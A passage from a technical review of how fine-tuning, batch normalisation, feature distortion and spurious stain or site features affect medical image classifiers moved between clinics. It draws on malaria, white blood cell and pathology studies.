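Full fine-tuning again beat head-only fine-tuning by a wide margin, even without the colour transform. Training first on other laboratories' cells made a large difference, unlike in the malaria experiments. One likely reason is that there were only 100 labelled local white blood cells, compared with several hundred malaria cells, so the network had much more to learn from other laboratories' images. Chossegros and colleagues don't say whether their network started from ImageNet weights. If the version trained only on local images started from random weights, comparing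 against its score of 0.48 would exaggerate how much the Barcelona and Munich cells helped.

Training only the final layers can be enough for some tasks. Ramos, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *A transfer learning approach to identify Plasmodium in microscopic images*, froze the ImageNet weights of six networks, trained new final layers to separate infected from uninfected cells, and reached an average AUC of 99.41% with the best one. The task was fairly easy because the images were already cropped to single cells. Only 220 of the 6,222 cells came from the researchers' own laboratory in Porto Velho, Brazil, and Ramos and colleagues give no separate result for them, so a network could have failed on many of the local cells and still scored well overall.

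These differences may arise because head-only fine-tuning can only reweight existing features. If a different scanner or stain changes what those features respond to, the earlier layers have to change too.

### Measuring the same laboratory before and after

Breast slides from two French medical centres provide a more direct test. In *Multicenter automatic detection of invasive carcinoma on breast whole slide images*, Peyret, Pozin and colleagues (2023) trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on 952 slides from the first centre. The second centre used the same type of stain but a different scanner. The network's accuracy was 0.51 on patches from the second centre's test slides. Fine-tuning on 72 of that centre's slides, from 18 patient folders, raised it to 0.96.

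Accuracy is a poor guide here, because always answering "no cancer" would score 0.92 on those patches. The adapted network found 87.8% of the cancerous patches (its sensitivity), and 70.6% of the patches it flagged were cancerous (its precision). These figures can't be reliably compared with those from before fine-tuning, because the sensitivity and precision published for the earlier network don't fit an accuracy of 0.51, even if the labels were accidentally swapped. When Peyret and colleagues combined the patches into a verdict for each slide, the adapted network flagged all 22 slides with cancer in the second centre's test set. Those slides came from four patient folders.

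They also tested the adapted network at its original centre, which most adaptation studies don't do. Its accuracy there fell from 0.92 to 0.75, barely above the 0.74 it would have scored by never reporting cancer. Fine-tuning had overwritten part of what the network learned from the first 952 slides. A hospital group that adapts one classifier to several laboratories should therefore keep a separate version for each.

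Mixing old and new images during fine-tuning might prevent this loss, but it can weaken the adaptation. When Chossegros and colleagues fine-tuned on 100 local and 100 older images, mean accuracy at the new sites was 0.74, well below their result with local images alone.

Mixing worked better in a malaria study. In *Tile-based microscopic image processing for malaria screening using a deep learning approach*, Shewajo and Fante (2023) used an object detector, a network that draws a box around each parasite instead of giving one answer per image. The detector was pretrained on COCO, a set of photographs with everyday objects marked by boxes, so this isn't a pure case of ImageNet pretraining. They cut each photograph of a thick smear into overlapping tiles to keep the tiny parasites visible. They trained the detector on smears from Bangladesh and tested it on two outside datasets, before and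 after adding some images from those datasets to its training set.

| Outside dataset | Local training images | Sensitivity before → after (%) | Average precision before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resolution smears from 133 people | 958 | 75.1 → 94.7 | 57.8 → 83.4 |
| Smears from a hospital in Uganda | 664 | 86.3 → 96.3 | 71.1 → 73.1 |

Sensitivity is the share of parasites the detector finds, and it depends on how confident the detector must be before it reports one. Average precision summarises the detector's precision across all levels of sensitivity. On the first dataset both rose sharply, so the detector had become better at telling parasites from stain and debris. On the Ugandan smears, sensitivity rose by 10 points but average precision by only 2. Much of the gain in sensitivity may have come from reporting more candidates, including false ones, which a lower confidence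 threshold might have achieved without further training.

The scores before and after retraining aren't perfectly comparable, because Shewajo and Fante tested the original detector on each complete outside dataset but the retrained one only on the 118 and 100 images they had held back. They split the Bangladeshi smears by patient but don't mention doing so for the outside ones. If images from the same patient were in both the training and test sets, the scores after retraining could be inflated.

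Some studies measure how much performance drops at a new site but not how much local fine-tuning restores. Pfeil, Amro and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-support system for live detection of Leishmania parasites from microscopic images*, trained another COCO-pretrained detector on skin samples from Libya and Palestine. *Leishmania* parasites cause skin ulcers and, in the most severe form of the disease, attack the internal organs. The system recognised 91% of the infected images in its own test set, but 72% to 77% in public datasets from Iran and Ethiopia without local fine-tuning. Specificity fell from 90% to between 75% and 80%.

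Pfeil and colleagues expect local fine-tuning to close the gap, but they didn't try it on either dataset. They mention that researchers who trained on the Iranian images reported 100% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Those researchers used other networks and their own test split, so their result shows only that the images contain enough information for a much better score.

Fine-tuning also helps little where accuracy has not dropped to begin with. Most of the Libyan and Palestinian images came from an advanced laboratory microscope, and 164 came from a cheap portable one. The detector trained only on the laboratory images classified 92% of the combined test images correctly, compared with 91% after fine-tuning that included images from the portable microscope. Only about 25 of those test images came from the portable microscope, too few to reveal a modest gain. A clinic should test a classifier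 on its own patients before labelling images to retrain it, because retraining may be unnecessary.

### How many local labels were enough

The white blood cell study most closely resembles the situation of a small clinic. Chossegros and colleagues used 100 labelled cells from each of four large collections and 20 to 25 from each of three small ones. They used none from an eighth, because the network already classified its 72 cells well. After fine-tuning, accuracy was above 80% on every collection. Using more or fewer labels in the large collections changed overall accuracy only slightly, but more labels improved results for rare cells.

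One hundred labels were too few for those rare cells. In one collection from Munich, the adapted network recognised 96% of neutrophils, the most common white blood cell, but only 28% of monocytes and 13% of basophils. Choosing 100 cells in their natural proportions gives the network hardly any basophils to learn from. A clinic that needs to recognise a rare cell or parasite stage should set a minimum number of labels for that class, even if this means searching more slides.

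The number of labels needed also depends on how varied the earlier training was. In *Pan-tumor T-lymphocyte detection using deep neural networks*, Wilm, Ihling and colleagues (2023) trained ImageNet-pretrained detectors to find immune and tumour cells in head and neck cancers. They then adapted the detectors to other cancers by adding one labelled slide and training only the output layers. One laboratory prepared and scanned all the slides, so the shift was between tumour types, not between clinics.

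The scores below are average precision for finding tumour cells, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training slides | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 head and neck | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 1 head and neck, plus 1 of the new type | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 22 head and neck | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 22 head and neck, plus 1 of the new type | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 10 of the new type only | 0.78 | 0.67 |

When a detector had little earlier training, fine-tuning on one new slide helped a great deal for breast cancer and slightly for lung cancer. It barely helped a detector already trained on 22 slides. Unlike the others, this study also includes a network that went straight from ImageNet to the new tumour type, and the comparison shows that 22 slides of another cancer could replace ten of the target cancer. Even one slide involves a lot of labelling, though. Wilm and colleagues marked well over a thousand cells on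 a typical slide, mostly with software, and labelling a slide by hand took about half an hour.

Around 100 images may help a lot when microscopes differ only in their optics and cameras. In *Application of Machine Learning in a Rodent Malaria Model*, Yanik, Yu and colleagues (2024) adapted a detector for human malaria to mouse blood, where its parasite counts had been off by about 100% on average. After training on 826 images from ten mice, the average error for the same parasite species was 10.74%. They then added 99 images from three other combinations of microscope, camera and lens, and report that the detector met the World Health Organization's top grade for parasite counting on those microscopes. All the blood came from laboratory mice, so it probably varied less than patients' blood does.

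Pfeil and colleagues suggest that 100 to 200 representative images would adapt their *Leishmania* detector to a new site, but this is an untested guess. Peyret and colleagues leave the minimum number of slides to future work.

The most useful study design for this question comes from lung ultrasound, not microscopy. In *Improving the Generalizability and Performance of an Ultrasound Deep Learning Model*, researchers set performance targets in advance, then fine-tuned the model on increasing amounts of outside data until it met them. This took a third of the outside dataset, which had 641 clips from 238 patients at three hospitals. The final model had a sensitivity of 0.917 and a specificity of 0.817. A malaria clinic could do the same by labelling smears in batches of 50 and stopping once the classifier reached a sensitivity agreed beforehand.

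The clinic would need a second set of labelled smears to know when it had reached the target, and this set may have to be larger than the training set. One hundred labels may be enough to adapt a network, but they are too few to show that it is safe to use. If the adapted classifier found 27 of 30 infected patients, its estimated sensitivity would be 90%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 74% to 97%. If it found 270 of 300, the interval would run from about 86% to 93%.

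## Why a fine-tuned network can fail at a clinic it has not seen

Fine-tuning on a clinic's own labelled images can restore a classifier's accuracy there, but a clinic without labels has to use the network as it is. Accuracy can then collapse even if the network has learned genuine signs of the disease and uses no spurious features. This can happen because batch normalisation makes the network depend on the stain and camera used for its training images, or because full fine-tuning damages pretrained features needed to classify the new clinic's images.

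### Batch normalisation and a change of stain

A batch normalisation layer replaces each value x in a feature map with (x − μ)/σ, where μ is the map's mean and σ its standard deviation. It then applies a learned scale and shift, which the example below ignores. During training, the layer calculates μ and σ from each batch of images and keeps running averages of both. After training, it uses those stored averages for every image, including images from other clinics.

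Suppose one filter in the malaria network responds to purple stain. On the training clinic's smears, its responses have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so normalization turns a typical cell's response into (1.0 − 1.0)/0.5 = 0. At another clinic, a stronger stain raises the mean to 2.0, and the same normalization gives a typical cell (2.0 − 1.0)/0.5 = 2. If the responses follow a bell curve, only about one cell in 40 scored that high at the training clinic, so later layers receive an extreme value for an ordinary cell. The network then sets negative values to zero, which removes half of the responses at the training clinic but almost none at the new one. Similar errors in other filters and layers can add up.

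Group normalisation uses the same formula but calculates μ and σ from each image separately, across all positions in a small group of feature maps. If the new stain adds 1.0 to every value in the group, the mean rises by 1.0 too, and the typical cell becomes 0 again. The correction is incomplete if the stain affects the maps in a group differently. It can also remove useful information, because it makes an image in which every cell is unusually dark look more like an ordinary one.

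### White blood cells from another laboratory

Tsutsui, Su and Wen (2023), in *Benchmarking White Blood Cell Classification Under Domain Shift*, measured how much the choice of normalisation matters. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks to recognise five types of white blood cell, using 10,175 images from the public RaabinWBC collection. They tested them on 4,339 other RaabinWBC images from the same microscope, and on LISC, a collection with different staining and imaging equipment. They ran the training ten times with different random seeds.

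| Network | Accuracy, same microscope (%) | Accuracy, LISC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with batch normalisation | 98.53 | 23.11 ± 3.04 |
| The same, with fully connected layers added | 98.45 | 27.74 ± 3.44 |
| VGG16, no normalisation | 98.75 | 74.44 ± 2.72 |
| VGG16 with batch normalisation added | 98.68 | 33.74 ± 8.04 |
| ResNet-50 with group normalisation | 98.24 | 73.07 ± 2.07 |
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation frozen | 98.94 | 51.48 ± 7.14 |
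| ResNet-50, batch normalisation and early layers frozen | 98.67 | 74.28 ± 2.48 |

(The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals across training runs.)

Guessing at random among the five cell types would give 20% accuracy, and always answering "lymphocyte", the most common type in LISC, would give 23.0%. The standard ResNet-50 was therefore useless on LISC, although VGG16, an older design, still classified about three quarters of the cells correctly. All seven versions scored between 98% and 99% on the original microscope, so nobody could have predicted the failure on LISC from those scores.

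Unlike ResNet-50, VGG16 ends in large fully connected layers and has no batch normalisation. Adding such layers to ResNet-50 helped only slightly, whereas adding batch normalisation to VGG16 cut its accuracy on LISC by more than half. This is good evidence that batch normalisation caused most of the failure, although the comparison is imperfect because the version of VGG16 with batch normalisation also needed its own ImageNet weights.

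Freezing the batch normalisation layers means keeping the averages from ImageNet instead of replacing them with averages from blood cells. This raised accuracy on LISC to 51.48%, even though ImageNet photographs resemble neither laboratory's images, possibly because photographs vary more than blood smears, which would make the stored spread larger. If σ were 2 in the earlier example, the same change of stain would move a typical cell by only half a standard deviation. Tsutsui and colleagues suggest that keeping the ImageNet averages stops the network from overfitting to the training laboratory, but they don't test this explanation.

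Tsutsui and colleagues then froze the early layers as well and trained only the last 16, because ResNet-50 is deeper than VGG16 and might overfit more easily. Accuracy rose to 74.28%. But the equally deep ResNet-50 with group normalisation reached 73.07% without any frozen layers. The researchers can't explain why, and they describe the freezing as more of a hack than a well-founded solution.

LISC has only 257 images, and every training run was tested on the same ones, so the confidence intervals reflect only differences between runs. On a different set of 257 cells, a score of 74% could easily move by five points in either direction. The three best results are therefore effectively tied, though a shift of that size is far too small to explain the gap between 23% and 74%. LISC is also only one unseen site, and the networks were trained without artificial colour changes. Training with such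 changes might have made them less sensitive to stain.

Results from two newer ImageNet-pretrained networks support this explanation. A vision transformer reached 69.77% on LISC, and ConvNeXt reached 67.35%. Both use layer normalisation, a special case of group normalisation that also does not use stored averages.

Changing the normalisation left some errors. One typical ResNet-50 with group normalisation recognised all 56 neutrophils in LISC but only 17 of the 55 basophils, a class that made up 2% of the training images.

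A similar result appears in electron microscopy, where images have no colour. In *Towards Generalizability and Robustness in Biological Object Detection in Electron Microscopy Images*, Giannios, Chaurasia and colleagues trained six detectors to find mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, in samples from cancer patients, then tested them on three sets of mouse brain images. Replacing batch normalisation with group normalisation raised average precision by 32.3, 31.5 and 27.0 points on the three sets, and every detector improved on every set. Deeper networks gave no consistent improvement. Training on images with artificially altered contrast, sharpness and noise helped less, adding 7.5 to 19.8 points.

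Some of these gains may be unrelated to the change of laboratory, because group normalisation also added 5.1 points on held-out images from the cancer patients. Detectors usually train on a few images at a time, which makes the batch averages unreliable. The task was also to find a normal cell structure, not to diagnose a disease. Still, both studies suggest that a clinic planning to share its classifier should be wary of batch normalisation, even if the network does very well on the clinic's own images.

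### How fine-tuning can damage good features

The second mechanism begins when a clinic replaces the ImageNet head with one that starts from random weights. The network's first predictions are then wrong even if its features are excellent. Full fine-tuning reduces the error by changing both the head and the features, so the features change to suit a head that has barely been trained. Kumar and colleagues call the resulting damage feature distortion.

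"Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution" analyses a simplified network that computes v·Bx, where x is the image as a list of numbers, B turns it into features, and v is the head. If e is the network's error on a training image, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is 2e vxᵀ, so fine-tuning changes B only along the directions of the training images. If a pattern u is at right angles to all of those images (xᵀu = 0 for each one), its features, Bu, never change. The head, however, is adjusted to fit the features that do change. At a clinic where u is common, the network can fail because its head was not trained on the unchanged features.

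A small example shows how this can leave an error. Suppose an image consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct answer is x₁ + x₂. The pretrained network has a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the feature already equals the correct answer. The head multiplies this feature by v, so the correct value of v is 1. In the clinic's training images, x₂ is always 0.

- Head-only fine-tuning brings v to 1, and the network is right for every image, including those where x₂ isn't 0.
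- Full fine-tuning from v = 0 changes v and b₁ together until v × b₁ = 1. With very small training steps, b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1, so training ends at about b₁ = 1.27 and v = 0.79. Since x₂ was always 0, b₂ is still 1.

Both networks are perfect on the clinic's own images. For an image from elsewhere with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the correct answer is 2, but the fully fine-tuned network gives 1.79. If the clinic trains the head first, v reaches 1 while b₁ is still fixed. The training error is then zero, so further fine-tuning doesn't distort the feature, and the network gives the right answer for both the clinic's images and the image from elsewhere.

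The proof that this happens more generally assumes that the network is linear and that the head starts from random weights or zero. It also assumes that the pretrained features are close enough to ideal for both the training site and the unseen one, and that images from the unseen site contain patterns absent from the training images. Under these assumptions, the error at the unseen site stays above a certain level throughout full fine-tuning, so stopping early can't remove it. The proof for training the head first is narrower because it assumes perfect pretrained features, in which case training only the head would be enough. The case for training the head first therefore depends mainly on experiments.

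Kumar and colleagues ran those experiments on photographs, drawings and satellite images, but not on microscopy images. They compared accuracy on images like the training set with accuracy on ten shifted test sets, such as photographs for a network trained on sketches.

| Training method | Accuracy, familiar images (%) | Accuracy, shifted images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
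| Head-only fine-tuning | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Head first, then all weights | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Training the head first gave the best average in both columns. Even when the researchers used the shifted images to choose when to stop training, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for head-only fine-tuning.

They also measured how far the features moved on one dataset of animal photographs. Full fine-tuning moved them by an average distance of 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The theory predicts more movement for familiar images, but the difference is small, so it is weak evidence for that part of the theory. Training the head first reduced both movements about twentyfold, which is clearer evidence for the remedy.

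Freezing the features was no longer an advantage when the theory's assumptions failed. With weaker pretrained features, full fine-tuning beat head-only fine-tuning on shifted images from the same set of animal photographs, by 71% to 66%. Full fine-tuning also did better, by 92.3% to 82.7%, when the test images closely resembled the training images.

For microscopy, the most doubtful assumption is that the pretrained features are already good. In the tissue experiments by Ciga and colleagues, frozen ImageNet features did little better than those of an untrained network. If the pretrained network has no feature for the disease, preserving its existing features can't help much at any clinic. Feature distortion is probably not the only factor. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* examines both distortion and networks' tendency to favour simple features.

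### Tissue from five hospitals

Researchers often test cross-site accuracy on Camelyon17-WILDS, a benchmark that *WILDS* (2020) introduced. It contains 455,954 patches of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients at five hospitals. The network predicts whether the centre of each patch contains tumour. Three hospitals supply the training images. Researchers use images from the fourth to choose settings and images from the fifth for the final test.

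The first baseline, a DenseNet-121 convolutional network trained from scratch, scored 98.7% on new patches from the training hospitals and 65.8% at the test hospital, where guessing gives 50%. When the researchers used the fourth hospital to choose the settings, accuracy rose to 70.3% at the test hospital and fell to 93.2% at the training hospitals. Results at the test hospital varied widely across ten training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

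*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) explains that the training patches come from only 30 slides, and that the patches used to test accuracy at the training hospitals come from those same slides. This overlap inflates accuracy at the training hospitals and probably exaggerates the drop at the test hospital. The patient counts in *Evidence Field for Histopathology* (2026) add up to 26 for the three training hospitals. The test hospital contributed ten slides, so even an excellent score there would be little evidence of how accuracy varies across many hospitals.

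*How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (Kumar, Shen et al., 2022) compares several fine-tuning methods on the benchmark. The table shows the results for a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP, which learns from web images and their captions instead of ImageNet labels. SGD and AdamW are two procedures for updating weights. SGD uses the same learning rate for every weight, while AdamW takes smaller steps for weights whose gradients are consistently large.

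| Training method | Accuracy, training hospitals (%) | Accuracy, unseen hospital (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Head-only | 96.1 | 92.6 |
| Full, SGD | 99.4 | 86.8 |
| Head first, then full, SGD | 99.0 | 94.1 |
| SGD with the first layer frozen | 99.5 | 94.3 |
| Full, AdamW | 99.5 | 95.7 |
| Gradual unfreezing | 99.3 | 96.5 |

With SGD, the results match the feature-distortion theory. Full fine-tuning did better than head-only fine-tuning at the training hospitals but worse at the unseen one. Training the head first and then the whole network did better than either method at the unseen hospital. With AdamW, however, full fine-tuning did better than head-only fine-tuning at both the training hospitals and the unseen one, so changing all the weights doesn't have to harm accuracy at a new hospital.

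Kumar, Shen and colleagues trace much of the difference to the first layer. In many recent networks, this layer's gradients are far larger than those of other layers, so SGD changes it too much. Freezing the layer, which holds less than 1% of the weights, raised accuracy at the unseen hospital by 7.5 points.

Freezing the first block also worked for a ResNet-50 pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, a network closer to what a small clinic might use. Its accuracy at the unseen hospital rose from 90.4% to 95.2%, while accuracy at the training hospitals stayed at 99.5%. AdamW was less dependable. A vision transformer pretrained on the same photographs reached 87.9% accuracy at the unseen hospital with AdamW and 92.6% with SGD.

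By 2025 and 2026, strong pretrained networks had little room to improve on this benchmark, but smaller networks still performed poorly. Kumar, Shen and colleagues had already reached 96.5% accuracy with their best network. *THUNDER* (2025) reports F1 scores of about 97 to 99 for new heads trained on several frozen pathology foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on tissue slides. F1 is a different measure from accuracy, and these scores show success at an unseen hospital only if the head was trained without labels from that hospital. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* also warns that good results from training only the head can overstate how robust the features are when the benchmark is carefully prepared.

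A DenseNet-121 trained from scratch for *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) still did worse at hospitals it had not seen. It scored 96.6% on held-out patches from the training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at the other two hospitals. In *SemaNorm* (2026), a ResNet-18 scored 78.1% at the test hospital without colour correction, 85.7% with an established method that adjusts slides to a common stain, and 91.6% with a new method that also tries to preserve cell structure. Stain differences therefore seem to cause much of the drop, though the new method's extra gain suggests that preserving cell structure during correction also matters.

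### When to freeze and when to train

Full fine-tuning easily beat head-only fine-tuning in the BreaKHis comparison, where the network was tested on images from the same site it was fine-tuned on. Full fine-tuning changes the network's features to suit that site's images, which helps with that site's patients. At an unseen hospital, head-only fine-tuning sometimes does better, because those changes can disturb features that were already useful there.

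Freezing the pretrained features can protect accuracy at other clinics if those features are already good, but full fine-tuning may be better at every clinic if they contain little information about the disease. The best methods on Camelyon17-WILDS trained most or all of the network but limited how much the useful pretrained features changed.

Both mechanisms might also explain why the French breast cancer network became less accurate at its original centre after fine-tuning at a second one. Training could have distorted features the network needed for the first centre's slides. It could also have replaced the averages the network had stored from those slides, since a standard ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation. The drop in accuracy alone can't show which mattered more.

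Freezing a network's features does not guarantee consistent results at a new clinic, because the head can still combine them in different ways. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) tested this by training diverse heads on a single frozen Camelyon17-WILDS network. The heads' accuracy at the unseen hospitals varied more than that of complete networks trained from different random seeds.

For a clinic that will use the classifier only on its own patients, full fine-tuning is usually the better choice. If the clinic plans to share the classifier, training the head first is an easy precaution. Pathology researchers did this in *WILSON* (2026), freezing a pretrained network for the first two of five epochs while they trained a new head on breast cancer slides. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) note in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* that which other layers to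 freeze depends on the kind of shift.

The clinic should compare candidate networks on images from another site, because accuracy on its own images may lead it to choose the wrong one. *Supervised Contrastive Learning of Environment-Invariant Representations* (2025) found that networks with higher accuracy at the Camelyon17-WILDS training hospitals tended to have lower accuracy at the unseen one. In the CLIP experiments, full fine-tuning with SGD and with AdamW differed by 0.1 points at the training hospitals but 8.9 points at the unseen one.

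## Spurious features learned from the local images

The failures described so far can affect even a network that has learned to detect parasites. A network can also fail at a new clinic because it learned to detect something else, such as a stain colour that happened to accompany infection in the training images.

### What makes a feature spurious

A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formally divides an image's features into core features, whose distribution for a given label is the same in the training and test images, and spurious features, whose distribution differs. In a malaria classifier, the parasite's shape could be a core feature and the background colour a spurious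 one, because parasites look similar in infected smears everywhere but the background colour varies with the stain.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) illustrates how shortcuts differ from overfitting with a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned these positions, so it did well on new pictures arranged in the same way but no better than guessing once the shapes moved. A network that had memorised individual pictures would have failed even on the new pictures with the same arrangement.

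A shortcut is harder to tell apart from plain domain shift, in which a new stain or camera changes how real signs of the disease look.

| What goes wrong | New images from the same clinics | Images from another clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to noise | Poor results | Poor results |
| Shortcut | Good results | Poor results if the feature no longer accompanies the disease |
| Plain domain shift | Good results | Poor results if the signs of disease look too different |

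A drop in accuracy at a new clinic is therefore not proof of a shortcut.

A real biological difference between groups of patients can also act as a spurious feature. Young children's blood contains a larger share of lymphocytes than adults'. If most of a clinic's infected smears come from children and most of the uninfected ones from adults, a network could use lymphocytes to predict malaria. Under the formal definition above, the lymphocytes would be spurious only if their link with malaria differed between the training and test images. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses a broader definition based on whether the feature is relevant to the task. Under that definition, the lymphocytes would be spurious even if malaria were more common in children everywhere, because the purpose of a smear is to find parasites. The broader definition is more useful to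 a clinic, which can't check whether the link holds at every place that might use its software.

Networks can detect such differences between patients. In *Hidden Variables in Deep Learning Digital Pathology*, Schmitt, Maron and colleagues (2021) trained a network to distinguish melanoma slides of patients aged 48 or under from those of patients over 78. Its accuracy averaged 87.5% across the two groups.

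### A stain that predicts infection

Suppose clinics A and B each send 500 blood smears to train a malaria classifier. Clinic A's stain is bluer, and more of its patients have malaria.

| | Infected | Uninfected |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 400 | 100 |
| Clinic B | 100 | 400 |

A rule that ignores parasites and calls a smear "infected" if it has A's stain and "uninfected" otherwise would be right for 800 of the 1,000 smears. It would also score about 80% on a random split, because the test set would contain the same mixture. Its AUC would be 0.8.

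A third clinic uses A's stain, but only 20% of its smears are infected. The rule labels every smear infected, so its accuracy is 20%. Its AUC is 0.5 because every smear gets the same score. If the clinic used B's stain instead, the rule would label every smear uninfected. Its accuracy would be 80%, but it would miss every infection.

A real network would probably combine the stain with evidence of parasites. Suppose a smear contains a speck that is equally likely to appear in infected and uninfected blood. The best estimate of the chance of infection is 80% at clinic A and 20% at clinic B, so a network that can tell the two stains apart makes fewer errors on the training images. At the third clinic, it would estimate an 80% chance of infection for this smear when the correct figure is 20%. It would label a smear uninfected only if the evidence against infection was stronger than four to one.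 It would still classify clear cases correctly, but would make more errors on doubtful ones.

Training reinforces any feature that lowers the error, including spurious ones. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, networks tend to rely on a spurious feature when it is easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant ones. Stain colour is likely to be both, since it affects the whole image, while a parasite may cover only a few pixels.

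In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) produced this kind of failure with lymph node tissue from two Dutch hospitals, although their networks were pretrained on tissue images, not photographs. Accuracy was above 90% when each hospital supplied equal numbers of tumour and normal patches for training. It fell below 50% when one hospital supplied all the tumour patches for training and the test set reversed the pairing.

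### What remains when all the images come from one clinic

Fine-tuning only on clinic A's smears removes this confounder. The infected and uninfected smears then have the same blue stain, so the network can't use the difference between A's stain and B's to tell them apart. The network may still learn that 80% of smears are infected, which would make its probabilities too high at a clinic with less malaria. A new threshold can correct much of that error.

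Other confounders can remain within the clinic. Suppose clinic A collected its infected smears from a hospital ward over two years, and one technician prepared all the uninfected ones from blood donors in one afternoon. The dye batch, the lamp setting and the technician's way of spreading the blood would help to predict the label. Splitting the images by patient would not reveal the problem, because the donor smears in the test set would share the same dye and technician as those in the training set.

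Slides from one laboratory differ in ways that a network can detect. Schmitt and colleagues trained networks to distinguish melanoma slides dated two years apart. At a hospital in Kiel, balanced accuracy was 82.0% for 2014 and 2016, 83.5% for 2015 and 2017, but only 56.7% for 2016 and 2018. These results would be consistent with a change in slide preparation around the end of 2015. At a Heidelberg institute, the two comparisons gave 56.1% and 63.2%, so the year is not always easy to detect. When the researchers scanned the same 54 slides on two scanners, a network identified the scanner every time.

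The date matters most for rare diseases. A clinic might need to search ten years of archives to find enough positive cases but take its negative cases from last month. A slide's age and staining procedure would then predict the diagnosis. The clinic can avoid this by choosing negative cases from the same years.

Slides prepared at different times can also cause plain domain shift. In *Impact of stain variation and color normalization for prognostic predictions in pathology*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned every layer of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 to predict whether lung cancer would spread to the central nervous system. One laboratory cut two sets of slides from the same tissue blocks about eight months apart. Networks trained on one set had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.74 on other patients' slides from that set, but 0.53 and 0.52 on the same patients' slides from the other set.

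Each network trained on only one set, so it could not have learned to predict the outcome from differences between the two sets. The failure is therefore evidence of domain shift, though the networks may also have used some unknown spurious feature within a set. Batch normalisation, which ResNet-18 uses, could be part of the cause, but it is unlikely to be all of it because a vision transformer pretrained on tissue slides also failed. Each test set had only 36 patients, but both directions of the experiment gave nearly the same result.

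Stain normalisation, which adjusts an image's colours to match reference slides, did not solve the problem. Lin and colleagues tried one method that separates the two dyes mathematically and another that uses a neural network to redraw the image in the training slides' colours. Neither raised the AUC on the other set above 0.61. The neural network also changed the appearance of the cell nuclei, which could remove or imitate signs of disease.

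Fletcher, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Tile-Based Classification of Paclitaxel Exposure*, fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 to identify the dose of a cancer drug from images of cultured tumour cells. They used 310 images from a single dataset and reached 97% accuracy on a random split. The model also correctly classified many image tiles that contained no visible cells, which is another warning sign of spurious features. The drug may have changed the culture around the cells, or the background may have differed between dose groups for some unrelated reason.

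### How easily a network can identify a hospital

The Cancer Genome Atlas resembles the two-clinic example on a larger scale, because its hospitals differ in both their slides and their patients. Howard and colleagues examined six types of cancer in more than 3,000 patients and found that tumour stage varied between hospitals for every type. Among the hospitals with at least 20 breast cancer slides, only two had a majority of patients whose disease progressed within three years. A network that could recognise those two hospitals could use that information to help predict progression.

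The researchers then trained networks to identify the hospital from the slide. The average AUC ranged from 0.964 for one type of lung cancer to 0.998 for one type of kidney cancer. A network given only the patients' clinical characteristics averaged 0.623, so differences in those characteristics can't explain most of the result. The rest comes from a site signature, meaning the colour, texture and processing traits that reveal where an image was made.

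The signature remained when Howard and colleagues reduced colour differences with two standard forms of stain normalisation and two forms of greyscale. The average AUC for identifying the hospital stayed above 0.850 for every cancer, with greyscale lowering it most. Normalisation reduced some differences in average colour, but it had little effect on texture, measured by how the brightness of neighbouring pixels is related. Texture is also hard to standardise safely because it carries information about the tumour.

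A simulation showed that even a small stain difference can reveal a slide's group. Using breast cancer slides from a single hospital, the researchers chose 23 of 69 patients as targets and trained a network to pick them out. They increased the hue, saturation and brightness of the targets' slides by up to 5%. When all the targets were altered this way, the AUC was 1.00. The most effective normalisation method, again greyscale, lowered it to 0.934.

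They also varied how many of the targets had tumours without oestrogen receptors, a biological difference visible in the tissue. Having more of these tumours made the targets easier to identify, but this effect disappeared as more targets received the altered stain. Because they deliberately tied the altered stain to the target group, the simulation can't show how often such a link arises in real hospitals. It does show that a slight change in colour can outweigh a real difference between tumours.

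Howard and colleagues got these results with Xception, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, after replacing its last layer with a hidden layer of 500 units and a new output layer. They did not train the same network from random weights, so the study doesn't show whether pretraining made the site signatures easier to learn.

### Keeping each site in one fold

Cross-validation divides a dataset into several parts, called folds, and tests the network on each in turn after training it on the others. Site-preserving cross-validation puts all of a hospital's slides in the same fold, so the network can't learn that hospital's signature in training and use it in testing.

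Hospitals have different mixes of patients, so the folds can end up unbalanced. Howard and colleagues choose the arrangement that minimises the sum of (n − N/k)² over all folds and outcomes, where n is the number of patients with a given outcome in a fold, N is the total number with that outcome, and k is the number of folds.

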